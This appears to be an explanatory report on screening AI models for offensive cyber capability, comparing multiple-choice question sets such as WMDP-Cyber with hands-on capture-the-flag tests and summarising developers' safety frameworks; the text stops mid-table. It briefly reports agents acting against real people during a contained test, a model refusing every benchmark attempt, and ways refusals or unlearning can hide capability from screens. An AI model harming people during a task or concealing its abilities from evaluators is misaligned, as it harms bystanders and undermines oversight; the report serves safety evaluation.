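# Knowledge Tests as Screens and Early Warnings for the Cyber Capabilities of AI Models

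## What knowledge tests and hands-on tests measure, and why assessors use both

AI developers, government institutes and independent evaluators test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find out how much the models could help someone attack computer systems. They mostly use two kinds of test. In a knowledge test, the model answers a fixed set of security questions, usually multiple choice and without any tools, and a program marks the answers. In a hands-on test, which many papers call an agentic test, the model has to complete a security task in a sandbox, a set of machines sealed off from everything else. It runs as an agent, meaning that software lets it issue commands, read the results and decide what to try next.

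A knowledge test takes little enough time and staff to run on every model a developer builds. A hands-on test takes more of both, but it measures something much closer to what an attacker would want from a model. An assessor with a small team can therefore give every model the knowledge test and run hands-on tests only on the models that score well. This is safe only if a model that does badly on the knowledge test would also do badly on the hands-on tests, which is not obvious.

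### A question and a task

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published several thousand four-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The security part, WMDP-Cyber, holds roughly 2,000 questions (the count differs between versions of the paper; one lists 2,225). A harmless question in the same style, invented here for illustration, might run:

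*A function written in C sets aside 16 bytes for a name, then copies in whatever the user typed without checking its length. Which weakness does this create?*

- A. A race condition
- B. A buffer overflow
- C. An SQL injection
- D. A weak encryption key

The answer is B, and any introductory course covers it. Many of the real questions are more specialised. Li and colleagues grouped them by the stages of an attack: gathering information about a target, finding a weakness and building something that exploits it, launching the exploit, and keeping control of the machine afterwards. About two thirds of the questions concern the second stage, and many of those require the model to read assembly code, source code or captured network traffic. Li and colleagues emphasised this stage because finding a flaw in a valuable target and writing the exploit can take skilled people years. Only 21 questions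 deal with gathering information.

Running such a test takes very little computation. The software presents a question, checks which of the four letters the model gives the highest probability, and compares that letter with the answer key. Random guessing scores 25 per cent on average.

A common format for hands-on testing is the capture-the-flag task, which comes from competitions among human hackers. The organisers hide a secret string, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable system, and competitors exploit the weakness to read it. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) uses 40 such tasks from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The fastest human team took two minutes on the easiest task and almost 25 hours on the hardest.

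In MOTP, for example, one of the 40, the model receives the source code of a small website with a one-time-password login, and the address of a running copy. The login page's code contains a username and password. The code that checks the one-time password compares values so loosely that an input of the wrong type gets through. The model has to notice both faults, send the live site a request that uses them, and read the flag that comes back. The files it can read contain only a dummy flag, so understanding the code is not enough to complete the task.

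The model works inside a Linux system stocked with security tools. At each step it writes a command, and the test software runs it and returns the output. Zhang and colleagues allowed 15 steps and one attempt in their main runs, and in others they allowed three attempts and counted the best. Here too, a program marks the result, by checking whether the flag is correct. Because that gives no credit for partial progress, they also split tasks into smaller questions, such as which file contains the account credentials. In their sample run on MOTP, GPT-4o had the smaller questions to guide it. It named the wrong file for the password-check bug but still captured the flag. This is one run of an old model, but it shows that a model can answer a question about a task wrongly and still complete the task.

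Li and colleagues write that a high score on WMDP does not make a model unsafe, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into the steps of an attack. A low score suggests that it lacks the knowledge to help much. Screening depends on that second claim, which for cyber rests more on argument than on evidence. The paper checked whether WMDP stands in for more dangerous knowledge by comparing its questions with 122 withheld biology questions, and the check included no security tasks.

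### What the expensive test costs

The price difference between knowledge tests and hands-on tests has changed. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran a 39-task version of Cybench three times on each of a range of models, giving the agents a command line and Python. The whole set cost about $30 to $95 in model fees for most of the leading models, excluding servers and staff. Model fees therefore give a developer little reason to call a standard capture-the-flag set too expensive to run.

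Most of the expense of hands-on testing comes from building and securing the tests. In late 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, ran a test called Zero Energy. It is a cyber range, a simulated company network that the model must break into from end to end. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and models solved it the first time AISI used it. Model fees are small by comparison. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for the newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so a dozen runs would cost around $2,000. Containment adds to the expense. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest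 cyber tests after agents acted against real people during one of them, and added tighter internet controls and live monitoring before resuming. An assessor who leaves out a hands-on test therefore mainly saves specialists' time, along with some of the useful life of a test that is hard to replace.

Hands-on tests can also understate or overstate what a model can do. In the runs by Kassianik and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 scored zero on Cybench because it refused all 117 attempts before issuing a command. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4 per cent, then 87.2 per cent after OpenAI had verified the testers' account, though Kassianik and colleagues caution that other conditions may have changed between the runs. A low score on any test may also reflect too little elicitation, the evaluators' term for work to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. *A Survey of LLM-Driven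 Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers and concluded that capture-the-flag tests tend to overstate what models can do against real systems. It adds that all-or-nothing scoring cannot separate real skill from a good fit with the test. Hands-on results are still the best measure available for judging a question set, but assessors should expect some noise in them.

### Capability thresholds

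Neither kind of test has a natural pass mark. Developers separately decide what counts as dangerous by setting a capability threshold, which is the level of real offensive ability at which their policy requires stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (systems with decent defences) or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI then requires protections against misuse before outside release, tighter security around the model and, for large-scale use inside the company, safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. A model reaches Critical, the higher threshold, when it can find and exploit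 previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. At that level, OpenAI requires the safeguards to be in place during development.

These definitions don't set a percentage score, so assessors have to judge how hard a "reasonably hardened" target is and which test results would show that a model can deal with one. OpenAI uses what it calls indicative thresholds, which are scores chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have reached the level. It also treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on ability, since better tools and prompting keep appearing. A hands-on test can directly measure part of what the definition of High describes, but linking a knowledge test score to the threshold requires other evidence, because a knowledge test doesn't directly measure any of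 it.

### Deciding which models go further

When cheap tests on many models decide which of them get costlier tests, the procedure is a tiered assessment. The cheap test at the front is the screen, and the score that sends a model onward is the cut-off score. In its simplest form:

```
new model
 └─ knowledge test (the screen)
     ├─ score below the cut-off ──────> no hands-on test
     └─ score at or above the cut-off ─> hands-on test
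         ├─ below the capability threshold ─> ordinary safeguards
         └─ at or above the threshold ──────> stronger safeguards
```

Real procedures have more steps and more room for judgement, and developers differ in how they arrange them. Given the prices above, it would make sense to run automated capture-the-flag tasks after the questions and before anything like Zero Energy.

The screen can make two kinds of error. A false alarm sends a model that is below the capability threshold to hands-on testing, which takes staff time and some money. A miss is a model that has reached the threshold but scores below the cut-off, and the developer may then release it without the safeguards that its own policy requires. Lowering the cut-off reduces misses but produces more false alarms, and the right balance depends on error rates that the assessor has to estimate.

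Those rates are hard to estimate when assessors give hands-on tests only to models that score high on the knowledge test. The hands-on tests reveal false alarms, but a capable model that scored low is never tested, so the miss goes unrecorded. A screen could therefore miss models for a long time while its records showed only a few weeks wasted on false alarms. The only way to find these misses is to give hands-on tests to some models that scored low.

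A knowledge test could miss a capable model if the model refuses security questions, answers them badly because of a clumsy prompt, or remembers few facts but is good at reading code and trying things out. The last case seems plausible for a task like MOTP, where both weaknesses are visible in files the model can open. A patient agent can find in those files some of the facts it would have to recall for a multiple-choice question.

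How much such a failure matters depends on how the assessor uses the score. If scores are used to choose which models get hands-on tests, they need only put the models in roughly the right order, and a generous cut-off makes up for some of the errors. Developers can also run the questions during training on checkpoints, saved copies of an unfinished model, and treat the score as an early-warning indicator, a measurement that should rise before the dangerous ability appears. For this use, the important thing is lead time, the gap between the warning and the ability. If the warning comes too soon, the developer runs an extra round of testing, but a warning that comes after the ability appears is useless.

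The most demanding use of a knowledge test is to support a rule-out, the conclusion that a model is below the capability threshold. More testing usually follows a ranking or a warning and can correct a mistake, but a rule-out ends the testing. Showing that a model lacks a capability is also harder than showing that it has one, which takes only a single successful attack. A low score shows inability only if the model was trying, if the questions cover knowledge that an attack requires, and if the model couldn't make up the gap with tools, documents or further training once it was in use. Li and colleagues write only that a low-scoring model "likely" lacks the knowledge, which is about as much as a question set can show by itself.

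An assessor who uses a knowledge test to choose which models get hands-on tests can easily start using it to rule models out. Suppose an assessor ranks twenty models by their knowledge-test scores and has the staff to test five of them hands-on. This is a proper use of the knowledge test if the records list the other fifteen as untested. If a later document lists those fifteen as below the threshold, somebody has mistaken their low priority for testing for a finding about their capabilities.

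### Frontier models on hands-on tests in late 2026

There is little left to screen for in the strongest models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run, although its designers had not planted a way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with one further run lost to an infrastructure fault.

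The conditions favoured the models because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than the designers intended. According to Help Net Security, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the evaluation company Irregular, supports the caution about evasion. The model succeeded in every network-attack and vulnerability exercise among the company's individual challenges, but scored only 52 per cent on evading detection, about the same as its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. However, AISI did not try every way of getting more out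 of the models, and it described its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post.

Some hands-on tests are also saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on one of them, ExploitBench. Other tests can be so hard that failing them is only weak evidence of limited capability. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy in every attempt, yet OpenAI had already assessed that model as High. OpenAI wrote that preliminary evaluations of Astra, which it had not yet released, were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level.

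Assessors would run hands-on tests on Astra's successor whatever it scored on a knowledge test. The decision is less clear for models somewhat behind the frontier: smaller ones, fine-tuned versions of older ones, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tests as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

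## How developers decide which models get costly testing

Several AI developers publish their rules for choosing which models get expensive tests. Hardly any of these rules concern computer security alone, because they are part of broader safety policies that also cover biological weapons, loss of control over a model and other dangers. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluation organisation METR lists nine developers whose policies state how often they evaluate their models. The list does not include Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA, which also have safety policies.

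The most detailed accounts come from Microsoft, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both companies belong. They disagree about what the cheap initial test should measure. Microsoft tests general ability, without security questions, and does not test low-scoring models further. OpenAI runs some automated tests for the dangerous ability itself on every model it covers.

### Which models the rules cover

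A developer decides which models to screen before it runs any tests. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated February 2026, applies the screen to any model covered by the frontier-model requirements of laws such as the EU AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. It also applies the screen to any model that Microsoft substantially fine-tunes, whether the model is its own or another company's. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on narrower material, and Microsoft counts it as substantial when it takes more than a third of the computation used to train the base model. If Microsoft doesn't know how much computation another company's model took, it sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

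That is a high limit for fine-tuning. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the limit is 10²⁵. A team could use 10²⁴ operations to teach it to write exploits, a very large amount for fine-tuning, and reach only a tenth of the limit. Microsoft narrows the gap with two other rules. It repeats the screen at least every six months on models the framework covers, and it reassesses a model that has already had a full assessment if later fine-tuning might affect a dangerous capability. The second rule does not cover models that never had a full assessment, such as those with weak general scores.

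OpenAI relies more on judgement. Its Preparedness Framework covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already deals with the risk. This includes every frontier model meant for outside release, any agent that goes well beyond current abilities (even if only OpenAI's staff will use it), and any big change in how people can use an old model, such as releasing its weights. Smaller updates and distilled models (small models trained to imitate larger ones) are covered only if they turn out unexpectedly capable. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of senior staff, decides unclear cases.

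A model judged to have no "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold therefore never takes the screening tests, so the developer must make that judgment without their results. OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a model distilled or fine-tuned from a parent below High, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. This is sensible for a model compressed to run faster, but less so for one trained on security material, because that training is meant to produce a gain.

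Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a 2025 report on industry practice, describes two ways developers exempt models from these assessments. Some set a floor on training compute and don't assess models below it unless they have specialised abilities. The forum gives the example of a model trained mainly on biological sequences, and a small model trained mainly on exploit code would seem to qualify too. Developers also typically leave out models that they expect to remain well below the frontier on real-world tasks and on broad measures such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The forum considers this early screening sufficient evidence of lower risk. But developers can make that forecast before training, when the model has no score to support it. An assessor who relies on this rule should at least run the benchmark once the model exists and check the forecast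 against the result.

### What the cheap tests measure

Microsoft calls its screen a leading indicator assessment. It consists of benchmarks (standard test sets) for six abilities:

- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- reasoning over long texts
- spatial understanding
- autonomy, planning and tool use
- advanced software engineering

Microsoft regards these abilities as precursors of the dangerous capabilities it tracks, which include offensive cyber operations. Nothing on the list tests knowledge of security, though software engineering and tool use are fairly close to what an attacker needs. The company picks benchmarks that are hard enough to distinguish between the best models, measure an advanced ability rather than a commercial application such as predicting financial markets, and have enough questions to average out random variation in the answers.

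The screen runs four times in a model's development: during and after pre-training (the long first phase, in which the model learns from large amounts of text), after post-training (the later phase, which shapes it into a usable assistant) and before deployment. It then runs again every six months, even for models that scored low, to detect gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Microsoft says it also needs the screen to keep the workload down, since it builds and uses many models designed for speed rather than ability.

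OpenAI's automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, are closer to the capability threshold. They measure proxies for the threshold, and every covered model takes the whole suite before deployment. Each test has its own indicative threshold. OpenAI says it relies on automation because it now releases models more often and because improvements in reasoning can add abilities without as much new training.

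A scalable evaluation need not be a knowledge test. OpenAI's published example is biological and covers information a weapon-maker would need at five stages, from the first idea to release of the weapon. The framework gives no matching example for cyber, but an automated set of capture-the-flag challenges would fit the definition as well as a list of questions would. Even for these evaluations, OpenAI asks testers to elicit capabilities with the model's strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version that almost never refuses, and to consider fine-tuning if the weights will become public. Putting multiple-choice questions to the ordinary public version of a model with a plain prompt is a weaker screen than the one OpenAI describes.

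The Frontier Model Forum calls the cheap stage of testing a relative capability assessment. The developer compares the new model with models it has already assessed, mostly on automated benchmarks. The new model passes if it is less capable than one judged safe without safeguards, or about as capable as one whose safeguards will carry over to it. The strength of such comparisons needs separate examination. The forum's list of common benchmarks includes both general tests and WMDP. Developers may start with part of a benchmark and run the rest only if the first scores come near an area of concern. This saves little on a test as cheap as WMDP-Cyber, and it adds another point at which a capable model can miss further testing.

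### After the first scores

Microsoft gives any model that shows "frontier capabilities" on the screen a much larger evaluation, which it calls a deeper capability assessment. It does not state a qualifying score in its account of the screen. The deeper assessment includes adversarial testing and serious elicitation. Testers may fine-tune the model for the dangerous task, connect it to tools or run several copies together, and Microsoft wants the effort to match the resources of the relevant attackers. The assessors then weigh the results with factors outside the model, including what attackers could already do with existing tools and open-weight models. They rate the model low, medium, high or critical in each area, and models rated high or critical in any area get further review and safeguards before deployment.

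At OpenAI the scores go into a Capabilities Report, which the Safety Advisory Group reviews. According to OpenAI, the group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive may involve outside evaluators, attacks by human experts, or anything else the group requests.

If every scalable evaluation stays below its indicative threshold, OpenAI lets the group decide that the model has reached neither High nor Critical capability and close the assessment. The group also has the rest of the evidence, including any doubts about the tests, and can instead ask for a deep dive into a low-scoring model if it distrusts the results.

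OpenAI states this asymmetry more openly in its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as the company's public summary of its safety rules under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The framework says that some evaluations can help to rule out a threshold, but that passing them does not show that a model has reached it. A low score on such a test counts as evidence that the model is below the threshold, while a high score leads only to further assessment. This is a reasonable way to screen models if any model at High would pass the tests. If a capable model can still fail them, a low score is much weaker evidence.

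The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* on AI Lab Watch, a newsletter critical of AI companies' safety work, criticizes the April 2025 text because OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on ability, although the tests are meant to establish an upper bound. A developer can get an upper bound by adding a safety buffer, an estimate of how much the score would rise with better elicitation, but the framework doesn't include one. OpenAI has since written that it applies "appropriate safety margins" and that it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. This answers part of the criticism, but OpenAI doesn't state how large the margins are.

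In-depth testing can take several rounds. OpenAI's preliminary evaluations of Astra left open whether the model was at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, reported that the company had gathered more evidence, run additional evaluations and now believed the model was at that level. No quick test could have settled that question, and a screen would not have helped OpenAI decide whether to keep testing.

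According to the Frontier Model Forum, relative assessments take days and are often enough for models that are behind the frontier or only slightly improved. If the comparison cannot clear the model, the developer moves to a bottleneck assessment, which tests for a specific ability whose absence would stop an attack. For cyber, the forum mentions testing skill at evading detection and using capture-the-flag challenges calibrated against human experts. This stage takes a few days to a couple of weeks after the testers receive the model, and longer if they find something worrying.

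A model that clears every known bottleneck may go on to a threat simulation assessment, in which testers act out a large part of an attack. For example, they may ask the model to find new flaws in test software and chain them into a complete attack without human guidance. The forum calls such studies extremely resource intensive and suggests that periodic studies of the overall risk may work better than a new one for every model. It also says that in practice assessors often run the stages in parallel or go back and forth between them.

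By these figures, leaving a model out after the knowledge questions usually saves a specialist team at most a week or two. Larger savings, on the scale of the work behind Zero Energy, come only when a model is close to being tested in a threat simulation. A developer that already has automated hands-on tasks has little reason to be strict about which models get past the questions.

### Who can stop the process

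The Frontier Model Forum reports that most frontier developers keep their assessment teams separate from the teams that build models. Some also separate assessors from the final decision-makers, so that assessors aren't directly exposed to the pressure to release a model. Some developers write down their methods and scoring rules before testing, which stops anyone from changing the standard after seeing the result. The forum adds that fixing these in advance can backfire in such a new field, because testers often discover a test's flaws only by running it.

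At OpenAI, an advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* predicts that neither the group nor the board would prevail against the leadership in a dispute. That is one critic's forecast, but the framework does leave the final decision to executives who also have a product to launch. OpenAI brings in outside testers only if it judges that a deployment warrants deeper testing. Microsoft's rule is somewhat stronger, because the experts who decide whether to involve qualified outsiders must be independent of the team that developed the model.

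None of this helps much with models that the screen wrongly excludes from costly testing. OpenAI plans periodic deep dives to validate its scalable evaluations, which is the right idea, but its framework doesn't commit it to running any of them on low-scoring models, the only ones the screen could have missed.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting its April 2025 framework. OpenAI said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had promised an update before any model reached Critical. Astra was designated Critical two weeks after the August announcement, while the old version was still in place. No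 finished rewrite appears to have come out by 1 December 2026.

### When the next full assessment is due

Developers can also use elapsed time or growth in computing power, instead of a test, to trigger costly testing. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* divided the work into a preliminary assessment, a comprehensive assessment and a capability decision. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the preliminary assessment essentially consisted of checking whether six months had passed, or effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown more than fourfold, since the last comprehensive assessment. If either had happened, a new comprehensive assessment was due.

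A model can't fall below a trigger like this by refusing questions or being badly prompted, as it can with a test score. But the trigger takes no account of what the model can do, so a round of fine-tuning on exploits could go unnoticed for months if it used little compute. The same discussion includes a complaint that Anthropic promised only to make the check "routinely", when it could have committed to a full assessment at least every six months.

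One reply there, by a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, concedes that an earlier round of testing significantly under-elicited the models, but argues that they were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation probably would not have pushed them over. The Frontier Model Forum reasons similarly that even a large measurement error doesn't matter far from a threshold, while a small benchmark gain might matter close to one. This reasoning is sound, but an assessor can use it only with independent evidence that the model is far from the threshold, because the under-elicited test can't establish that alone.

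Anthropic has since reorganised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, is built around a Frontier Safety Roadmap and a series of Risk Reports, with provisions for external review. It has no chapter on preliminary or comprehensive assessments. People still quote the fourfold rule as Anthropic's practice, but it is worth checking against the new section on the scope and timing of Risk Reports.

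Google DeepMind (2024) began with a looser commitment, to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached one of its Critical Capability Levels, its equivalent of capability thresholds. Google DeepMind (2025) then made these tests part of a wider risk assessment that includes an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. The current edition, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from 17 April, when the company also introduced a new type of level, the Tracked Capability Level, in some areas. A commentary on it, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but objects that the framework still depends on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

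| Procedure | Cheap test | What leads to costlier tests | Who decides | Does a low score end the assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2026 | Benchmarks of six general abilities | "Frontier capabilities" on the benchmarks, with no score given | The rule sends the model on; independent internal experts decide whether to bring in outside testers | Yes, until the next screen, at most six months later for covered models |
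| OpenAI, 2025 | Automated proxies for each dangerous capability | A score at an indicative threshold, or a request from the Safety Advisory Group | The group recommends; company leadership decides | It can, if the group agrees |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2025 | Comparison with earlier models, mostly on benchmarks | Closeness to a threshold, a large jump or a new kind of ability | Differs between developers | Usually, for models well below the frontier |
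| Anthropic, earlier policy | A check on time and compute, with no score | Six months, or more than fourfold growth in effective compute | Anthropic, in a separate capability decision | No score to end it; no full assessment until a trigger is met |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 onwards | Early-warning evaluations | Approach to a Critical Capability Level | Google DeepMind, internally | Only until the next periodic round |

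### General ability or security knowledge

A developer that worries about cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control can screen for all three with one set of general test scores. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing foundational abilities, such as mathematical reasoning and scientific understanding, because they correlate strongly with performance in specialised areas, so the developer needn't test every area exhaustively. Microsoft considers general benchmarks the most useful leading indicator currently available, though it doesn't publish the comparison behind that view.

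General questions are also less affected by refusals. A model that refuses hands-on tasks, as Claude Fable 5 did on Cybench, might also refuse questions about exploits, but it is unlikely to refuse algebra. Developers also work hard to get high scores in reasoning and coding because they advertise them, whereas a high score on hazardous knowledge brings only more testing and restrictions.

The main objection to screening with general benchmarks is that a model can get better at attacking computers without getting much better at anything else. A company that fine-tunes an older model on exploit code, reverse engineering and records of past intrusions might see no change in its science scores. Microsoft's screen would miss such a model unless the software engineering benchmark picked up the gain. The forum acknowledges the problem and advises developers to have experts look for narrow improvements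 that general tests would miss. It also recommends separate assessments for new kinds of ability, such as operating a computer, where they could change the risk, even if the model's benchmark scores are below the frontier. But both remedies work only if someone already suspects the improvement, whereas developers can give a model a short list of security questions without suspecting anything.

A second weakness of general screens, which has grown since 2025, is that a model can be well behind the frontier and still need safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as cybersecurity. While that was true, a model far behind the frontier was very likely below the threshold too, so "well below the frontier" was a fair reason to skip the tests. Astra is now at Critical and GPT-5.6 Sol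 at High, so a new model that only matches GPT-5.6 Sol is a generation behind but still needs the safeguards for High.

The best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones on cyber tests, so this case is realistic. Any skip rule defined by the frontier should now refer to a fixed point, such as the weakest model known to have reached the threshold. Microsoft's phrase "frontier capabilities" needs the same care, because a model can fall short of today's frontier and still be well above where the frontier was when a company wrote its policy.

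General measures of capability could soon matter more. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards for the industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, the company wants to base capability limits on perplexity combined with other evaluations. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before a model crossed a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations.

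Perplexity takes little compute to measure, changes smoothly during training and can't be distorted by refusals. But according to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Missing those gains is a serious limitation for cyber, because an agent that works through a network for hours depends heavily on them. Outsiders also can't check the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

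Perplexity could be a better screen for cyber capabilities if assessors measured it on security writing. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers can compute it on domain-specific text during training, before ordinary benchmarks become usable. An assessor could track it on vulnerability reports and exploit code and on general text, then look into any model whose perplexity falls much faster on the security text. This would still not show whether the model can act on what it has learned.

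Microsoft intends to move from its general screen towards more direct assessment of dangerous capabilities, including offensive cyber operations, as evaluations mature. For cyber, rough tools already exist, and both question sets and standard capture-the-flag sets are cheap to run. Until there is better evidence on which of them predicts real ability, a developer with a general screen could add security questions and test a model further if it does well on either the screen or the questions. This produces more false alarms than one test alone, but the forum advises developers to err towards including too many models, because missing a harmful ability is worse than running an unnecessary assessment.

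## Choosing a question set and checking that it predicts hands-on results

An assessor who wants to add security questions to a general screen can choose from several public sets. A set is worth using only if it separates the models the assessor cares about and if models that score higher on it also do better in hands-on tests. Published scores usually show whether a set still separates models. Checking the link to hands-on results requires scores on both kinds of test for the same group of models, and developers have published few of these paired scores.

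### What to look for in a set

Even the best models should get some questions wrong. Microsoft admits a benchmark to its general screen only if the best models typically score below 70 per cent on it. When every strong model scores between 90 and 95 per cent, the differences between them may come from ambiguous questions and mistakes in the answer key. The 70 per cent rule is stricter than a cyber screen needs, because the screen has to separate models around the capability threshold, and the best models may be well past it. A set on which the strongest model scores 95 per cent still works if the weakest models that reach the threshold score about 75 and models below it score about 50. It fails if models below the threshold also score in the nineties.

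The fewer questions a set has, the more its scores depend on luck. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 80 per cent correct, that is 4.5 percentage points for 80 questions and 0.9 points for 2,000. A gap between two models is therefore unlikely to be chance only if it is at least about 12 points on the smaller set or 2.5 points on the larger one. Scores on parts of a set are less precise because they rest on fewer questions. The 21 WMDP-Cyber questions on gathering information, for example, are too few to support a score of their own.

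Public questions also tend to end up in training data. WMDP came out in 2024, before the January 2026 cut-off for pre-training data given in the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (xAI, 2026). A model that has seen the answers scores higher than its knowledge warrants. In a screen, this mostly causes false alarms, but it can also put models in the wrong order if one developer filtered the questions out of its training data and another did not. An assessor can check for leakage by writing a few hundred new questions of similar difficulty, or rewording old ones, and seeing whether the model's score drops.

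A developer can also lower a model's score. Li and colleagues built WMDP partly to test unlearning, a kind of training that removes chosen knowledge from a model. If a developer uses it to remove the material that WMDP-Cyber covers, the model will score low but may still read code and use tools as well as before, so assessors shouldn't screen that model with WMDP-Cyber.

Refusals lower scores too, so assessors should test the model with its safeguards off. xAI does this for its tests of dangerous capabilities. An assessor who has only the public version should count refusals separately from wrong answers and treat a score with many refusals as missing.

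Finally, the set's developers should be able to state which attack skills it concerns, as Li and colleagues did for WMDP-Cyber. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), topics that help only attackers are much harder to find in security than in biology or chemistry. A high score therefore partly reflects skills that defenders also need, which is acceptable in a screen as long as attackers need them too.

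### Five public sets

WMDP-Cyber has the most recent scores. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports 91 per cent for Grok 4.20, and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports 90.1 per cent for Grok 4.6. Both scores are well above Microsoft's limit. The set is large and clearly linked to attacks, but it has been public for more than two years.

CyberMetric, which Tihanyi and colleagues published in 2024, comes in versions of 80, 500, 2,000 and 10,000 questions. They used GPT-3.5 to draft the questions from standards, books and other documents, and had people check them. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, already got about 89 per cent on the longest version. The questions cover general security knowledge, much of it closer to what a professional certificate exam tests than to what an attack requires.

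CTFKnow contains about 4,000 questions on techniques from past capture-the-flag competitions, which links it more directly to hands-on tests than the other four sets. It also saturated early, with GPT-4o scoring 87.83 per cent.

CTIBench and SECURE mainly test knowledge used in defenders' work. CTIBench covers threat intelligence, the tracking of attackers and their methods, and GPT-4 got about 71 per cent of its multiple-choice questions right in 2024. SECURE covers the security of industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power networks. Some current models may still have room to improve on either set, but neither has much to do with writing an exploit. An assessor would first need to run a current frontier model on them to see how high scores now go.

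| Set | Main subject | High score to compare with | Use as a screen in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Stages of an attack, mostly finding and exploiting flaws | 91 per cent (Grok 4.20, April 2026) | Models clearly behind the frontier |
| CyberMetric | General security knowledge and standards | About 89 per cent (GPT-4o, 2024) | Small models only |
| CTFKnow | Capture-the-flag techniques | 87.83 per cent (GPT-4o, 2024) | Small models only |
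| CTIBench | Threat intelligence | About 71 per cent (GPT-4, 2024, multiple-choice part) | A supplement, after a new run on a current model |
| SECURE | Industrial control systems | Needs a new run | A supplement where industrial targets are the concern |

None of the five question sets distinguishes well between frontier models, but this is less of a problem because frontier models should get hands-on tests anyway. It is more useful to know whether WMDP-Cyber ranks less capable models correctly.

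### Models that have taken both tests

xAI's model cards, the documents it publishes with new models, are a rare source of scores on both WMDP-Cyber and Cybench. Besides the cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, the pairs come from xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). The Cybench figure is the share of tasks the model completed without being guided through smaller steps.

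| Model | Date of card | WMDP-Cyber (%) | Cybench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 62.1 | 22.5 |
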